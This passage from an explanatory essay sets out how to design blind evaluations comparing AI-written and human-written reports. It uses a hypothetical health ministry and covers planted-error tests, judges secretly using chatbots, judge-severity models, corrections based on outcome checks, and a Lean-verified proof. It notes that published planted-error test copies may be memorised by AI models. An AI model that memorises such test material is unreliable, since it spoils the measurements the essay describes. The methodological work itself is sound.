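Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure with expert judges. We don't know whether the second scores would predict later results better than the first, or whether having to give reasons would restrain a judge who dislikes AI. Judges might also become attached to their first scores and change them too little when they find a serious fault. Researchers could randomly assign panels to learn the works' origin at the start, halfway through, or not at all, and compare all three sets of scores with the works' later results.

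The procedure also needs an organiser who knows where each work came from. A conference usually has to rely on what authors tell it, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites an estimate that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. If only authors who disclose AI use get an extra round of scrutiny, even fewer will disclose it.

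## How should an evaluation be designed when the origin cannot be seen?

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether AI could take over some of its analysts' work. It collects 200 reports, 100 by AI and 100 by analysts. Each report uses hospital records to answer one question, such as how much a new discharge rule will reduce readmissions, and includes the code behind its figures. Twenty hospital statisticians score the reports from 0 to 10 without knowing who or what wrote them. Each report is scored by two of the statisticians.

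Those 400 scores alone would measure only how much statisticians like each report. To find out which reports are right, the ministry has to plan several other things before anyone starts reading.

### Deciding what to conclude

The ministry wants to test whether the AI system's reports are as accurate as its analysts' reports. This is a claim about the work, so the ministry can test it by looking for errors in the reports. Testing a claim about the maker, such as "our analysts understand hospital statistics", is harder. If the analysts could have used AI, even a flawless report wouldn't support that claim, and the ministry would need supervised work or an oral exam.

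The ministry should also record how it produced the AI reports. If an employee generated ten drafts per question and kept the best, the result would reflect the employee's judgment as well as the AI's ability. The ministry therefore uses one model and one prompt, and keeps the first draft. If it hopes to show that the AI and human reports are equally good, it also has to set the margin for an equivalence test before seeing any scores.

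### A human baseline that is really human

If the human reports included undeclared AI work, human and AI reports would look more alike than they are. The ministry could avoid this by taking human reports from its archive that were written in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. This takes little effort, but judges may recognize the human reports by their old software and references. The AI may also have been trained on these reports, or on later papers that contain the answers.

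Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI systems only on papers posted after the knowledge cut-off of every model they used, to keep the systems from relying on memory. But work that new could include undeclared AI help unless someone supervised how it was written. Older work avoids this problem, though AI systems may remember it.

Having the analysts answer new questions under observation, on ministry computers without access to AI, avoids both problems. If each report takes two days, this takes 200 days of analysts' time. People may also work differently when watched. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an in-person pilot with 88 students before studying AI use in online surveys, and some habits common online, such as browsing other websites, never appeared in the pilot. An analyst who normally phones a colleague or leaves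 a draft overnight may do worse under observation, which would make the AI look better by comparison.

The ministry chooses to observe the analysts, but lets them keep their usual hours, software and colleagues. Its result will apply to analysts working without AI. If the analysts normally use AI, the ministry needs a third set of reports, written by analysts using it.

### Keeping the judges from handing the job to a chatbot

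The judges may use AI too. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people through Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two websites that supply paid participants. From traces such as pasted text, they estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific used a language model, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but they could not confirm individual cases. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing AI-written ones. The other 56 may have received none, or may not have noticed them.

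Professional judges also use AI to do their judging. About a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, and some ICML reviewers used AI after agreeing not to. Mercor, a company that pays people to train and rate AI models, caught some contractors using AI to do the rating, according to a Futurism report that cites the Wall Street Journal.

Secret AI use can make a panel look better than it is. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If two of the ministry's judges paste their reports into chatbots, they will probably agree more than two judges who read the reports themselves, which will raise the panel's inter-rater agreement.

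Researchers have tried several ways to stop annotators from using AI. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) told its annotators not to use AI, blocked known browser agents (AI programs that operate a web page by themselves) and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they simply asked to avoid it, though few people on that site had used it even without the request. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

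Most of these methods look for signs in written answers, but a score of 7 looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. The ministry therefore asks judges to give a short reason for each score and cite a page of the report. It pays them by the hour, so they don't earn more by rushing, and tells them that its document viewer records copying. It also phones each judge to discuss two of their scores, picked at random.

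### Planting errors to test the judges

Medical journals tested their reviewers long before ChatGPT. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, all three papers reported randomised trials, a type of study in which reviewers should know what to look for.

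The ministry takes ten extra reports that have already passed every check it can run. It makes an altered copy of each, with one wrong number, one misreported source and one omission, such as not saying which patients the analyst excluded. Each judge reads two altered copies and two unaltered reports, mixed in with the rest, but never both versions of the same report.

Planted errors have to vary in difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was so basic that the models found nearly all of them. To make the errors hard enough, Litvak had to delete information as well as change it. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant versions of each kind of error, and spread them over several copies so that no copy contained an unrealistic number.

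The ministry's judges might do this well:

| Planted error | Chances to catch it | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Misreported source | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Omission | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All | 120 | 42 | 35% |

Given these shares, if the two judges of a report catch errors independently, both will miss a wrong number 16% of the time (0.4²), a misreported source 49% of the time and an omission 72% of the time. A high score from both is therefore fairly good evidence that the report's figures are right, but weak evidence that it left nothing out.

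The evaluation includes the unaltered reports because a judge who objected to every sentence would catch every planted error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker for both missed errors and false objections. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a sample of published papers.

The ministry can't conclude that its judges catch 35% of real errors. As Litvak points out, nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, and planted errors may not resemble natural ones. If most real errors are omissions, the true share is closer to 15%.

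### Strict judges and unreliable ones

Some judges are stricter than others, so a report's average depends partly on who happened to read it. The many-facet Rasch model, which the measurement specialist Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, estimates the quality of every report and the severity of every judge together:

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that the judge gives the report a score of k, θ is the report's quality, α is the judge's severity and τ_k is the difficulty of getting from k−1 to k. Suppose an average judge is equally likely to give a report a 6 or a 7. If a judge whose severity is one unit higher gives it one of those two scores, the probability that it is a 7 is only 27%, because 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27.

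The model works only if judges overlap in the reports they read. If Anna and Ben read all their reports together, and none of the other 18 judges read those reports, we can't tell whether low scores mean that Anna and Ben are strict or that the reports were bad. The ministry avoids this by changing the pairs of judges from report to report.

The model can also include a term for how much stricter each judge is with AI reports, to find judges who are unusually harsh on them. However, if all 20 judges marked AI reports down by the same amount, the model would estimate that the AI reports were worse.

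For yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a report is fit to publish, evaluators can use a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It starts with the majority verdict on each report and estimates how often each judge disagrees with the majority. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. It works best with more than two judges per report.

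The Dawid–Skene method also assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If three judges secretly used the same chatbot, they would agree so often that the method might rate them the most accurate on the panel. The ministry can check that rating with the planted errors, because it knows which reports contain them and can see whether the three judges catch more than the others do.

### Checks that don't depend on an impression

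An outcome check might show that a well-liked report is wrong. The ministry decides in advance how to score this check, again out of ten. A technician reruns the code and gives the report up to four points if its figures come out the same. A librarian looks up the references and gives up to two points if the sources support the text. Six months later, the ministry follows up with the hospitals and gives up to four points if the report's main prediction came true. Good writing can't raise this score, though it still involves judgment because someone had to choose how many points each part was worth.

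Running code and opening sources can reveal errors that even a careful reader misses. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions with and without tools for running programs and looking things up. On astrophysics papers, it caught 79% of the planted numerical errors without the tools and 91% with them. The one system that always retrieved the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. That advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, whose literature the models seemed able to recall without retrieving it.

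When no outcome is available, it can help to replace one broad verdict with many narrow questions. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, re-examined 188 debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor had won because the debtor never responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. Law students spent about 14 minutes per case working through a written list of legal requirements, such as whether the file included a sworn declaration. They found that 4% of the judgments had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them, and that 10% should have been for less money. The students still used judgment, but two people who disagree about whether a file contains a declaration can check the file.

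### The Riemann hypothesis, certified without reading

Mathematics has the strictest outcome check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), there was no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

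Mathematicians certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four reasons for full confidence: the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and several independent programs accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists results for all 175,187 modules of the code, with no errors.

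Using several checking programs is similar to using several judges, except that people wrote the programs separately so that they would not share faults. Breitner, who wrote one of them, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a bug in one checker would hopefully be absent from another. Such bugs became a more serious concern in 2026, when AI models got good at finding them. Breitner's checker has a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

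None of these programs depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The result concerns only the work and does not show how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a condition that no number can meet would make a theorem trivial to prove.

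Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean's users maintain, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. Other results are harder to interpret. In October, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the computer had proved in another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups.

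The ministry has no such program for hospital reports, but it has a similar problem when it reruns a report's code. The code may run perfectly and still address a different question from the one in the title, so a statistician has to compare the two.

### Correcting 200 ratings with 60 checks

Outcome checks take too long to run on every report. If each one takes ten hours, checking all 200 would take 2,000 hours. The ministry can instead check a random sample and use it to correct the ratings:

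corrected mean = mean rating of all works + mean of (outcome − rating) in the checked sample

The first part uses every rating, and the second estimates the average difference between the ratings and the outcomes. This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trustworthy measurements.

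The ministry draws 30 AI reports and 30 human reports at random and does the calculation separately for each group. A report's rating is the average of its two judges' scores.

| | AI reports | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, all 100 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Mean rating, 30 checked | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean outcome, 30 checked | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Mean of outcome minus rating | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Corrected mean | 5.8 | 6.6 |

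The judges rated the AI reports half a point higher than the human reports, but after the correction the AI reports are 0.8 points behind. A single correction for all 200 reports would not have shown this reversal. The average difference between outcome and rating across the 60 checked reports is −0.95, and subtracting 0.95 from both groups' ratings would leave the AI reports half a point ahead.

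The ministry also needs to know how precise the 0.8 is. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between outcome and rating, and the ministry checks n of the N reports on one side, then

standard error of a corrected mean = √[(s²/n) × (1 − n/N)]

With s = 1.5, n = 30 and N = 100, the standard error is 0.23 for each side, and the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is 0.64. The human reports are therefore better, though perhaps only slightly. With 20 checks per side, the margin would have been 0.83, too wide for the ministry to be sure which side was ahead. These margins apply to these 200 reports, and a prediction about future reports would be less certain.

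The ministry could also ignore the ratings and compare only the outcomes of the 60 checked reports, which gives a gap of 0.6. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error on that gap is 0.85, so using the ratings made the comparison noticeably more precise. Ratings help only if they are related to the outcomes. If they were as variable as the differences (a standard deviation of 1.5) but unrelated to the outcomes, using them would widen the margin to 1.06. Evaluators can guard against this by multiplying every rating in the formula by a number λ between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the ratings. They can use the checked sample to find the value that gives the smallest margin.

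Choosing which reports to check by lottery matters more than any of these refinements. If the ministry checked the AI reports that looked most suspicious, it would find more faults than average and apply too large a correction to the rest. It can also investigate suspicious reports, but should leave them out of this calculation unless the lottery picked them.

Yes-or-no verdicts need a slightly different correction. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how often two reviewers make the same criticism, which meant comparing 65,704 pairs of criticisms. They had an AI model do it and labelled 164 pairs by hand to measure its mistakes. The model recognised 87.1% of the pairs that really matched (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of those that didn't (its specificity). They then used the Rogan–Gladen formula:

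true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the model labels 10% of pairs as matches, the corrected share is 0.068/0.839, or 8.1%. The ministry could correct its judges' "fit to publish" verdicts in the same way, using separate error rates for AI and human reports.

### Letting the judges use an AI assistant

The ministry has banned secret AI use, but it could give every judge the same assistant openly. Worledge and colleagues tested an AI assistant with 66 law students reviewing debt cases. Those who had it were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement and 25.9% faster. It helped most when the students had to search long documents. The assistant quoted the passage behind each recommendation so students could check it. Earlier research found that explanations without such evidence can lead people to trust an AI's mistakes.

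Biswas and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 review system caught 64% of 783 planted errors, while a language model with a single prompt caught 43%. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of 100. The *BMJ* reviewers caught three out of nine, but their papers and errors were different, so these results don't show that AI is better than people at finding errors.

The choice of model greatly affects how many errors are caught. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence prompt and the same astrophysics papers, and the models caught 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors. A judge who relied on the third model might be reassured by its short list of errors, even though it had missed most of them.

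Using several models helps, but they can all miss the same errors. Together, all the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. If the 11 systems in the main results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact they all missed seven, all of them omissions. One paper no longer included a statement of whether the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed this out. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since a few systems were versions of the same model and some errors are hard for anyone to catch. Litvak didn't test human reviewers, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the omissions.

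This could make the ministry's comparison less fair. If AI tends to overlook missing information, an AI report may leave out the excluded patients and the judges' AI assistant may fail to notice. The same assistant might easily spot an analyst's arithmetic mistakes, so the judges would find more of the human faults than of the AI ones.

The ministry can reduce this risk by choosing an assistant from a different developer than the model that wrote the reports, though models from different companies share some weaknesses too. Judges should record a score before they see the assistant's list, and check each fault on it before changing that score. The ministry keeps both scores and also runs the planted-error test with and without the assistant. If the assistant raises the share of wrong numbers caught from 60% to 85% but the share of omissions caught stays at 15%, the judges know they still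 have to look for omissions themselves.

### What to publish

A reader who sees only "experts rated the AI reports higher" can't tell what the experts were able to notice. The ministry should publish at least the following:

| Information | The ministry's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Judges' expertise and time | 20 hospital statisticians, at least five years' experience, 90 minutes per report |
| Inter-rater agreement | Two judges within one point of each other on 68% of reports |
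| Attribution accuracy | 54% of 400 guesses |
| Planted errors caught | 60% of wrong numbers, 30% of misreported sources, 15% of omissions |
| Source of the human baseline | Written under observation in 2026, without AI |
| Share checked | 60 of 200 reports, 30 per side, chosen by lottery |

Kim and colleagues' study of AI reviewers is a good model for the first two rows. They report the positions of all 45 scientists, from doctoral students to faculty, and the total hours they worked. For 27 of the 82 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two ratings matched on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28 because nearly all the criticisms were correct. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.82. A reader who saw only one of these three numbers could be misled, so the ministry should publish the full table of paired scores.

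The judges should guess who wrote each report only after the ministry has stored their scores. Asking earlier would lead them to look for signs of AI and might change their scores. The ministry can then reveal the origins and let judges revise their scores with reasons, while keeping the blind scores.

The ministry should release the altered reports too, even though AI models may learn the answers and make those copies useless for another test. Litvak published everything on the grounds that other people can easily find ten new papers and plant new errors in them.
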